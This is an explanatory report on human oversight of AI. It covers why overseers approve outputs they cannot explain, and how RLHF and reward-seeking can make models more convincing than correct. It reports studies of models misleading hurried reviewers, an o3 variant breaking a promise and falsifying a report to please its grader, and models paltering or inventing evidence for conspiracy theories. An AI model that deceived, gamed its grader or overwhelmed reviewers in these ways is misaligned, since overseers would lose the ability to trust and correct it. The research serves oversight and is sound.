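# When overseers are convinced by AI outputs they cannot explain or check

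## What does it mean to be convinced without reasons one can state or check?

An overseer is a person who judges an AI model's output to train the model, approve the output or act on it. Overseers sometimes become sure that an output is right without reasons they could give a colleague or check themselves. Their approval is recorded like any other, but nobody else can examine its basis.

Suppose a company's payment service fails overnight and an engineer asks a model to find the cause. The model returns a forty-page analysis that traces the failure to a fault in the database. The engineer reads it, asks the model a dozen more questions, and gets a ready answer to each. With no doubts left, she approves the analysis and the repair it recommends. The next morning a colleague asks why the fault could not have been in the network. She cannot say, though she remembers that the analysis covered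 the network well.

Staff at AI companies describe something close to this in their own work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who on some days realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", and an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. The two quotes are individual remarks and describe lost understanding more than false confidence, but they suggest that people now often answer for work they have not followed.

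### Who oversees, and for what purpose

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when they see a risk. Its framework divides oversight into layers, in which some overseers correct single outputs as they appear, others retrain or redesign the system after watching many outputs, and others enforce regulations and contracts. The definition assumes that organisations appoint and train overseers, but in practice much of the work falls to ordinary users. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, stop to ask whoever is using them for permission, so the person who wants the job finished must also judge whether the agent is doing it safely.

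An overseer's judgement can serve as a training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out the sequence, developers first train a language model on demonstrations of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Finally the developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual formula for the middle step:

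P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the question, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The formula uses only which answer the rater chose, so a choice made by recalculating the result counts the same as one made because the rater liked the tone.

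Overseers also approve actions before an agent takes them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests to run individual commands but reject 39% of its plans. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session changed into a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the figures to support a product that replaces such requests, but neither fact easily explains the decline over a session.

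Much of that is habit, which differs from conviction. Conviction here means an overseer's confident belief that an output is right, whatever produced the belief. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, defines a rubber stamp as "approval invariant to content, which would have said yes regardless". The engineer with the forty pages is not a rubber stamp, because a sloppy analysis would not have convinced her. Her approval responded to something in the text, but neither she nor anyone else knows whether that was the evidence or the writing.

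An approval may later have to serve as evidence for an audit. In financial auditing, AUASB's *ASA 230 Audit Documentation* (2021), the Australian version of the international standard, requires a record from which an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job could understand the procedures, the evidence, the conclusions and the significant judgements behind the conclusions. Oral explanations alone are not adequate support. The American standard, PCAOB's *AS 1215*, contains the same test in the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026. The engineer's file would fail this test because it would contain only the model's forty pages and her signature.

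### Stating a reason and checking a claim

The engineer lacks both an articulable reason and a check, and people often have one without the other. An articulable reason is a ground for a judgement that she could put into words and another person could assess. A check is a test she carries out whose result depends on whether the claim is true, not on how well the model argued for it. She could check the claim by reproducing the failure on a spare machine, with and without the database fault, but not by rereading the forty pages.

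| | The overseer has checked the claim | The overseer has not checked the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Can state reasons** | Redoes a short calculation by hand and gets the same figure | Repeats the model's argument to a colleague without testing any step |
| **Cannot state reasons** | Runs a long proof through a proof checker, which accepts it | Comes away from a long, fluent conversation sure that the model is right |

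A model's mistake about a short script is an example of the top left cell. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a script containing a function that multiplies a random fraction by 10, rounds down and adds 2. The explanation from Google's model Gemma-3-27B gave the range of results as 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11, because rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9 before the 2 is added. Anyone who does this sum has both a reason and a check, and can show them to a colleague in two lines.

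In the top right cell, the argument is available but nobody has tested it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave three AI judges a security analysis from the model DeepSeek-14B. According to the analysis, null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory and overflow. All three judges accepted the analysis, although they had the code and a reference answer. Two human reviews rejected it. The functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character, so the 2n + 1 bytes that the program reserves for a text of n characters are enough for two copies and an end marker. Across three models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. These judges were models, but a person who passes on a model's argument without testing it is no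 better placed to notice such an error.

A stated argument at least gives a second reviewer something to examine. Overseers who don't check lose their independence from one another. Suppose each of three reviewers misses one false claim in ten. If they check separately and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss about one false claim in a thousand. If all three just pass on the model's argument, their approvals add no evidence beyond the argument itself. The same thing happens in a chain of approvals where agents supervise other agents, with a human at the top. Lumbroso observes that everyone along the chain has to take a bare approval on trust, whereas anyone with the standing to do so can examine a recorded reason.

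The bottom left cell is less troubling. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before it. An overseer who runs one may have no idea why the theorem holds, but the result depends on the proof, and a colleague can run the program again. Bodkin and colleagues write that approving AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless, which is too strong for this case. Still, a pass doesn't show that the formal statement matches the intended question, and every approval that cites the pass depends on the same program and the same translation of the question into a formal statement. When people carry out checks themselves, they can also make mistakes, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) counts two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person performs it wrongly.

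The engineer's case belongs in the bottom right cell. Her colleague can examine only the original forty pages. If the repair fails a month later, nobody can find out which passage convinced her, so nobody knows which of her other approvals to reopen. If the same pages also convince two more engineers, the company has three approvals that all depend on one source.

A case from criminal justice shows how such errors can go unnoticed. Lumbroso recounts that Virginia judges sentencing nonviolent offenders saw a ticked box when a risk score recommended an alternative to prison. The guidelines allowed them to follow or ignore the recommendation without recording a reason. In 2024 the economists Stevenson and Doleac found that Black defendants received sentences 12 to 24% longer than white defendants with the same risk score. The judges may have had reasons in each case, but because they did not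 have to record them, the pattern emerged only from statistics on many sentences, and the study could not recover the reasons for any single sentence. The study also gives no evidence that requiring judges to state reasons would have narrowed the gap.

### Explanation, persuasion and manipulation

An explanation shows why a claim holds or how a model reached it, which gives the reader something to assess. Persuasion is changing what someone believes, whether or not the evidence supports the change. An explanation can persuade, but so can a confident tone or a long answer.

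Writers on AI disagree about how broadly to define persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, counts any influence directed at a person's beliefs or behaviour as persuasion. It distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons the listener can scrutinise, from manipulation, which deliberately circumvents or weakens the listener's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead describes manipulation as influence that works without the target's full awareness or understanding. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving reasons that people can inspect and reject.

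The wide sense fits oversight better, because an overseer may notice only that her mind has changed. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), the most dangerous forms of manipulation influence people without their fully realising how or why. Researchers also have trouble telling manipulation from legitimate persuasion from the outside. Akbulut and colleagues measured changes in belief and behaviour in nine experiments with 10,101 participants, but they called the result "persuasive efficacy" because legitimate and manipulative cues could both have contributed to it. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how often it succeeded.

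The engineer could be in this position without anyone having manipulated her. The model may have been right about the database, and its forty pages may have contained every reason she needed, but she would still be unable to state those reasons herself.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation of a model's answer is plausible if it sounds right to the reader, and faithful if it reports what produced the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) drew this contrast for language models early on and argued that research overemphasised plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available tests rest on different assumptions.

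One way to test an explanation is to change the supposed cause and see whether the effect changes. In the case of the random numbers, the function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", and a natural guess is that the names misled Gemma into treating the inputs as the ends of the range. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. Their automated system produced thousands of explanations backed by experiments of this kind. They often found the written explanations compelling but judged that many were probably partly wrong, so they scored only the measured effects of the edits.

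Reading a model's working is a poor substitute for such a test. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) compared two steps in a model's written reasoning about a geometry problem. Both steps raise the possibility that the model has made an error, and they look equally important on the page. To measure what each contributed, they had the model continue many times from before and after the step and counted how often it reached the same final answer. One step did not change that rate, while the other, which uncovered a sign error in a point's position, raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

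Faithfulness and correctness are different, and an overseer may need only one of them. Someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true can accept a valid proof even if the model found the result another way. A faithful account of Gemma's mistake would be that it followed the names of the inputs, which doesn't support its answer. Faithfulness matters more when the overseer wants to know how the model will behave on the next problem. The explanations most people see are the furthest from the model's computation. Li and colleagues note that the version shown to users may favour clarity, company policy or persuasion over fidelity to the reasoning behind it.

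### Scalable oversight

All of this becomes harder when the model is better at the task than the person judging it. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways for a weaker judge to supervise a more capable system, for instance by giving the judge more computing resources or by having two models argue against each other, known as debate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cautions that these techniques might not scale to superhuman systems, and Bodkin and colleagues report no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

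## Why might a model become more convincing than it is correct?

Training on human approval rewards a model for answers that look right to reviewers, whether or not they are right. When reviewers cannot tell the difference, a reward model trained on their choices cannot either. A second cause is that models produce claims much faster than anyone can check them. Both can happen even when the developer does not want a misleading model.

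### Approval as a reward

An invented example shows how the first cause works. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and all 40 wrong answers come with thin, plain arguments. Reviewers approve 20% of wrong answers of this plain kind, but they approve 60% of wrong answers that come with a convincing argument. Further training then turns 20 of the plain wrong answers into convincing ones:

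change in approvals = 20 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 8

Approval rises by 8 points, but the model still gets only 60 of 100 answers right. The reviewers' false acceptance rate, the probability that they accept a false claim, doubles from 20% (8 of 40) to 40% (16 of 40). A developer who tracks only approval would think the model had improved.

Suppose reviewers approve 80% of correct answers, 60% of convincing wrong answers and 20% of unconvincing wrong ones. Making 20 unconvincing wrong answers convincing would add 8 approvals, while making them correct would add 12. Training therefore tends to favour correctness where the model can achieve it. On questions beyond the model's ability, a better argument for a wrong answer may be the only way to raise approval, and the same holds when the reward does not depend on the evidence. If reviewers tested the answers and approved only 25% of the convincing wrong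 ones, making the 20 wrong answers convincing would add only 1 approval instead of 8. This is part of the case for training models to give answers that people can check.

### An experiment with hurried reviewers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two small models with about seven billion parameters each. They distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and how it scores on the automatic stand-in for human judgement used in training. A model can exploit the stand-in without fooling people. An earlier summarising model earned high automatic scores with summaries that people could barely read. The problem is worse when text that raises the score also misleads the reviewer.

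In the reading comprehension task, the model received a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Reviewers in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate this, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, although each problem had 34 tests on average.

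After the model was trained, reviewers approved more of its answers in every version of the experiment, while the share of correct answers barely rose. The false acceptance rates below cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | False acceptance before training | False acceptance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
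| Reading, reward model built from general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model's wrong answers had become harder to catch, even though reviewers on the programming task spent slightly longer on its work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In the reading task, the model's arguments became more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. One reviewer accepted a wrong answer about open-access journals because of statistics the model had made up. In the programming task, the trained model wrote tangled code that reviewers could not follow, so they relied on their own tests. One such program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

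In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could score an argument only by how it sounded. The model in training saw only the opening of each passage, which for close to nine in ten questions was not enough to determine the answer. It therefore could not learn to answer correctly and could improve only by sounding right. They fixed these bugs for one experiment and switched to a newer model that could read the whole passage. Accuracy then rose during training from about half to about 70%, and they found no support for the original claim. They did not repeat the human reviews or rerun the programming task, where the setup had also cut off many of the problem descriptions.

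The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary training does. The original paper does not describe the missing passage as a deliberate choice, though it could be defended as a fair imitation of hurried reviewers, who cannot study several thousand words in three minutes. A narrower result about people still holds. Reviewers accepted more of a model's errors after it had trained on a reward computed without the evidence, even though they earned more for correct verdicts. The corrected rerun also fits the arithmetic above, because being right became the easier way to score well once the model and the reward had access to the passage.

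### Models that follow the grader

A model can become more convincing in this way without representing a reviewer at all, because training strengthens whatever scored well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether models also learn to act on beliefs about the grader, the automatic process that scores their outputs in training. The paper, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, calls this tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that tries to serve its users and a model that tries to satisfy its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want.

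The researchers therefore made what the grader rewards conflict with what OpenAI's leadership wants. They took intermediate versions of OpenAI's model o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks. For some copies, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that wants honesty. For the others, the documents reversed the two. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it.

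A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also instilled beliefs about trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use in code. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less.

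The study does not show that models shape their arguments to suit a human reviewer, because the models were unfinished, the grader was a program, and most of the tests involved code, but it does make that easier to imagine. Højmark and colleagues argue that a reward-seeking model with a flawed grader will pursue what looks correct over what is correct, and a reviewer with only three minutes is a flawed grader. More human feedback of the same quality would not remove the problem, because a model that correctly predicts what the reviewer will approve receives full reward.

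### More claims than anyone can check

Even a model that has learned nothing about its reviewers can overwhelm them with material. The best evidence comes from political persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets of persuasion. In three of the experiments, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

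The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The debaters had helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still moved opinions 4.1 points less than the AI did.

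The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when its replies were shorter and slower. Without limits, it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. In some conversations, the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and there it did no better than they did (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.6). It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell more than their ratings of its warmth.

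Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. This is a correlation between group averages, and the number of claims cannot fully explain persuasiveness, because the slowed AI still made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell whether each claim adds a little, whether a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that persuades a particular reader, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

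The last possibility would worry an overseer most, because it does not depend on what the claims are. Participants also could barely tell which persuaders were unreliable. A persuader's share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

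Suppose a model makes 25 factual claims to a reviewer in ten minutes, and she needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 50 minutes. In the ten minutes she has, she can check five if she does nothing else, which leaves 20 unexamined. If one claim is false and she picks her five at random, she has a one-in-five chance of finding it. If three are false, her chance of finding at least one is about even:

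1 − (20 × 19 × 18) / (25 × 24 × 23) ≈ 0.50

A reviewer who knows where errors tend to occur will do better than this. A colleague who typed only five claims in those ten minutes would have left her time to check them all. The engineer with the forty-page analysis of a failed payment service was even worse off, because each question she asked produced another batch of claims.

### Does truth have an advantage?

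Volume would matter less if true claims persuaded better than false ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI model then argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

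Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards argued for it, and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. With the standard version, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The two effects did not differ significantly in either experiment. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the theories as somewhat stronger than the arguments against them, by 4.11 to 3.84 on a five-point scale.

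In a third experiment, the researchers told the same standard model to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against a theory lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but arguing for one now raised it by only 4.6 points. The effect of arguing for a theory shrank partly because the model never really made the case it was told to make about 15% of the time. Often in those conversations, it began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it kept about 64% of its earlier effect.

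That remaining effect came mostly from true statements. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means misleading people with facts that are accurate but selected or stripped of context. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. A reviewer could find such claims correct and still approve a false conclusion.

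The fourth experiment gave newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief in a theory substantially when told to promote it, and between 41% and 89% of their claims in those conversations were false. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, so belief fell by 14 points. So whether truth had an advantage depended heavily on the model and its instructions.

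Participants had some resistance to being misled. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Corrections after the conversation lowered belief to below its starting level. Participants were also much less willing to post in support of a theory than to believe it a little more. But a correction requires someone who knows that the first conversation was misleading, and an overseer who is already convinced has no particular reason to seek a correction.

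### From the laboratory to the reviewer's desk

Results like these transfer poorly to ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 people who were given a chatbot for everyday tasks. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, that group's opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation on the same subject, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point in the first group and 21 in the second.

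The chatbot mentioned a basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Low exposure does not explain everything, because adjusting for the people the arguments never reached raises the estimate only to 0.068. A passing mention in a conversation about something else seems much weaker than a sustained argument. The sentences that named the policy totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

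*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds the same gap in politics. Voters, unlike people in experiments, haven't agreed to pay attention and can close the window. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, one campaign that sent AI chatbots to voters by text message reported that only 1.7% of them replied. Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. An election result has too many causes to be good evidence about any one of them, but the reply rate is direct evidence that few people were paying attention.

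The single open conversation, which had an effect of 0.36, is a closer comparison for a paid reviewer's work than the eight weeks of passing remarks. Velez and colleagues write that persuasion requires people both to receive a message and to accept it. A reviewer always receives the message, because she has to read the output to rule on it. Her exchange with the model stays on the subject it is arguing about, and she can ask questions for as long as she likes. She will often have no firm opinion about why a database failed, much as the participants in the conspiracy experiments started out unsure.

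When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading also matters less for a reviewer than for a voter. A voter has months to return to an earlier view before an election, but a reviewer's approval takes effect immediately, and the repair goes ahead or the answer enters the training data.

Other differences favour the reviewer. The models in the persuasion experiments were told to change people's minds, while a model at work is normally told to do a task. A reviewer may also have tests, expertise and colleagues to consult, and she knows that she is responsible for judging the output. How much this helps is uncertain, particularly for reviewers who seldom learn which of their past approvals were mistakes. The persuasion studies show that a model's text can persuade an attentive reader whether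 or not it is accurate, but they do not measure how often that happens in code review or scientific work.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI has written rules that bear on this in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version dated 29 October 2026. Two of its five core values concern influence over people, according to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). One, honesty and transparency, requires a model to tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts. The other, supporting human agency, means leaving people better able to understand a matter, decide and act on their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version close to the old one in philosophy and practice.

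The honesty value rules out the invented statistics about open-access journals. It would not rule out paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements, if it were applied only claim by claim. The value about human agency goes further, because a reviewer who approves an analysis she cannot explain is no better able to understand the problem.

*Claude's Constitution* contains Anthropic's rules for its general-access models. The company uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on the character and behaviour it wants, but warns that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to it. The conspiracy experiments included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which tried to persuade people of the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. About 41% of its claims in those conversations were false, though the researchers had explicitly allowed it to make up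 evidence.

A written rule competes with whatever training rewards. In the experiment with the broken promise, the late version of o3 had learned from documents in which OpenAI's leadership treated honesty as non-negotiable, and it still sided with the grader 87% of the time. But that version had received no safety training, the stage at which a developer would teach such rules. Even with that training, the rules depend on a grader that can recognise when a model has broken them, and a reviewer convinced by a misleading answer will mark it as honest.

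## Do a model's explanations help people catch its mistakes?

An overseer who doubts an answer can ask the model to explain it. She can then check each step of the explanation, and a flaw in one may show that the answer is wrong. But an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In most of the experiments below, explanations led people to accept more of a model's answers, whether right or wrong. They helped people catch mistakes mainly when they made the answer easier to verify.

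### Accuracy, agreement and recovery

Three measures describe how well people use a model's advice. Accuracy is the share of all their decisions that are right. Agreement with correct advice is how often they accept the model's answer when it is right. Recovery from wrong advice is how often they reach the right answer when the model is wrong. If the only choice is to approve or reject, every failure to recover is a false acceptance. With more options, a person can also fail to recover by rejecting the model's wrong answer and picking another wrong one.

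The invented numbers below show why accuracy alone is not enough. A model gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and reviewers approve or reject each one.

| What reviewers do | Right answers approved (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| See only the answer | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Also read a persuasive explanation | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| Also read an explanation they can test | 68 | 16 | 84 |
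| Approve everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation raises accuracy by four points, but the number of wrong answers that get through doubles from 8 to 16. Reviewers who approve everything do better still on accuracy, and they catch nothing. In general:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the share of the model's answers that are right, a is how often reviewers agree with correct advice, and r is how often they recover from wrong advice. Reviewers' accuracy depends less on recovery as the model improves. If a model is right 98% of the time, reviewers who catch every mistake are only two percentage points more accurate than reviewers who catch none.

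### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, reported these figures separately in an early experiment. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether each of 20 claims was true. Half were true, and each person had one of five kinds of help. Other crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool fact-checkers. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, a 2023 model that had read ten retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs and gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

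| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when the model's verdict was right | Accuracy when the model's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| The model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| One explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |

Over all claims, people with the explanation did about as well as people with the paragraphs (74% against 73%) and needed one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they trusted the model because they knew nothing about the subject.

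Compared with the paragraphs, the explanation raised people's accuracy by 8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 19 when the model was wrong. If those rates stayed fixed, people would be more accurate with explanations than with paragraphs for any model that is right more than about 70% of the time. For a model that is right 95% of the time, their accuracy would be 84% with explanations and 78% with paragraphs. An organisation that compared only these averages would choose the explanations, although people would then accept 65% of the model's mistakes instead of 46%.

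Showing participants a case for and against each claim brought their accuracy on claims the model had misjudged back up to 56%, but lowered their accuracy on claims it had judged correctly from 87% to 73%. GPT-3.5 could write a believable case for a false claim, such as the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The case for it repeated the false ranking as fact, while the case against it correctly ranked Torre fifth, and some participants believed the wrong one.

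Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but people may still be no better at noticing the mistakes that remain. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people a series of questions, each with a model's answer and explanation. Three quarters of the answers were wrong, and the researchers had made the explanations for those answers deliberately misleading. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on. In about 65% of cases they relied on the explanation, and in those cases they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 against 4.59 on average). When they relied on what they already knew, they trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (4.47 against 5.76), but they may have cited their own knowledge on the questions they found easy. The study measured stated trust, so it does not show how many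 wrong answers people would have approved.

The length of an explanation can have a similar effect. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), compared people's confidence in a model's answers with how often the answers were right. On multiple-choice questions, people who read the model's standard explanations generally believed it was more accurate than it was. The model's internal confidence was also too high, but it matched the model's accuracy much better. According to a review by Koch (2026), *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, these experiments had 301 participants, and longer explanations made them more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Volume also mattered in the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, but here a longer paragraph was enough to raise people's confidence.

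### More reliance without more accuracy

Explanations that are honest attempts to support the model's answer can also fail to help. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, recruited 320 people. Some predicted whether a person earned more than a certain amount, based on facts such as age and education. Others predicted whether a student would pass a class, based on facts such as study time and absences. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. Three groups for each task also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

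The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44). People followed the model more often when they saw an explanation, but the increase over seeing the prediction alone was significant only for the neutral explanation. The extremely persuasive version seems to have put some readers off, and it also made them slower to decide.

Following a fairly accurate model more often did not improve participants' accuracy, and an exploratory analysis suggests this was because their reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as their reliance on right ones, and in some groups more. Participants learned the correct answer after every decision, so they had a better chance than most overseers of finding out when to distrust the model.

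In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a model's answer from the effect of its explanation by revealing them one at a time. In their first study, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing. The students chose an answer, then saw the model's answer, and then either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the model. They could change their answer at each stage.

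The students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the model's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw its explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61), then rose to 3.81 after the explanation, even though accuracy did not improve. On the puzzles the model got wrong, accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. But with only 27 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

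### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

The same researchers then ran two studies comparing several kinds of support in separate groups of 20 students. One study used the visual puzzles, and the other used reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Everyone worked on ten problems, and the model was right on six of them. Some groups saw a model's explanation, while others saw the probability that the model gave each option.

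| Problem and support | Agreement with correct advice | Recovery from wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, model's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

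On the puzzles, people shown explanations corrected fewer than half as many of the model's mistakes as people shown probabilities. On the LSAT questions, people shown the model's explanations did best on all three measures and were more accurate than the model, which was right 60% of the time.

A later version of the paper has a new title and revised claims. The earlier version presented the puzzle results as evidence that fluent explanations hide a model's errors. In the revision, the difference in recovery on the puzzles narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). The revision describes the ranking as a pattern in the data and reports that no added support significantly improved accuracy on the puzzles over the model's answer alone.

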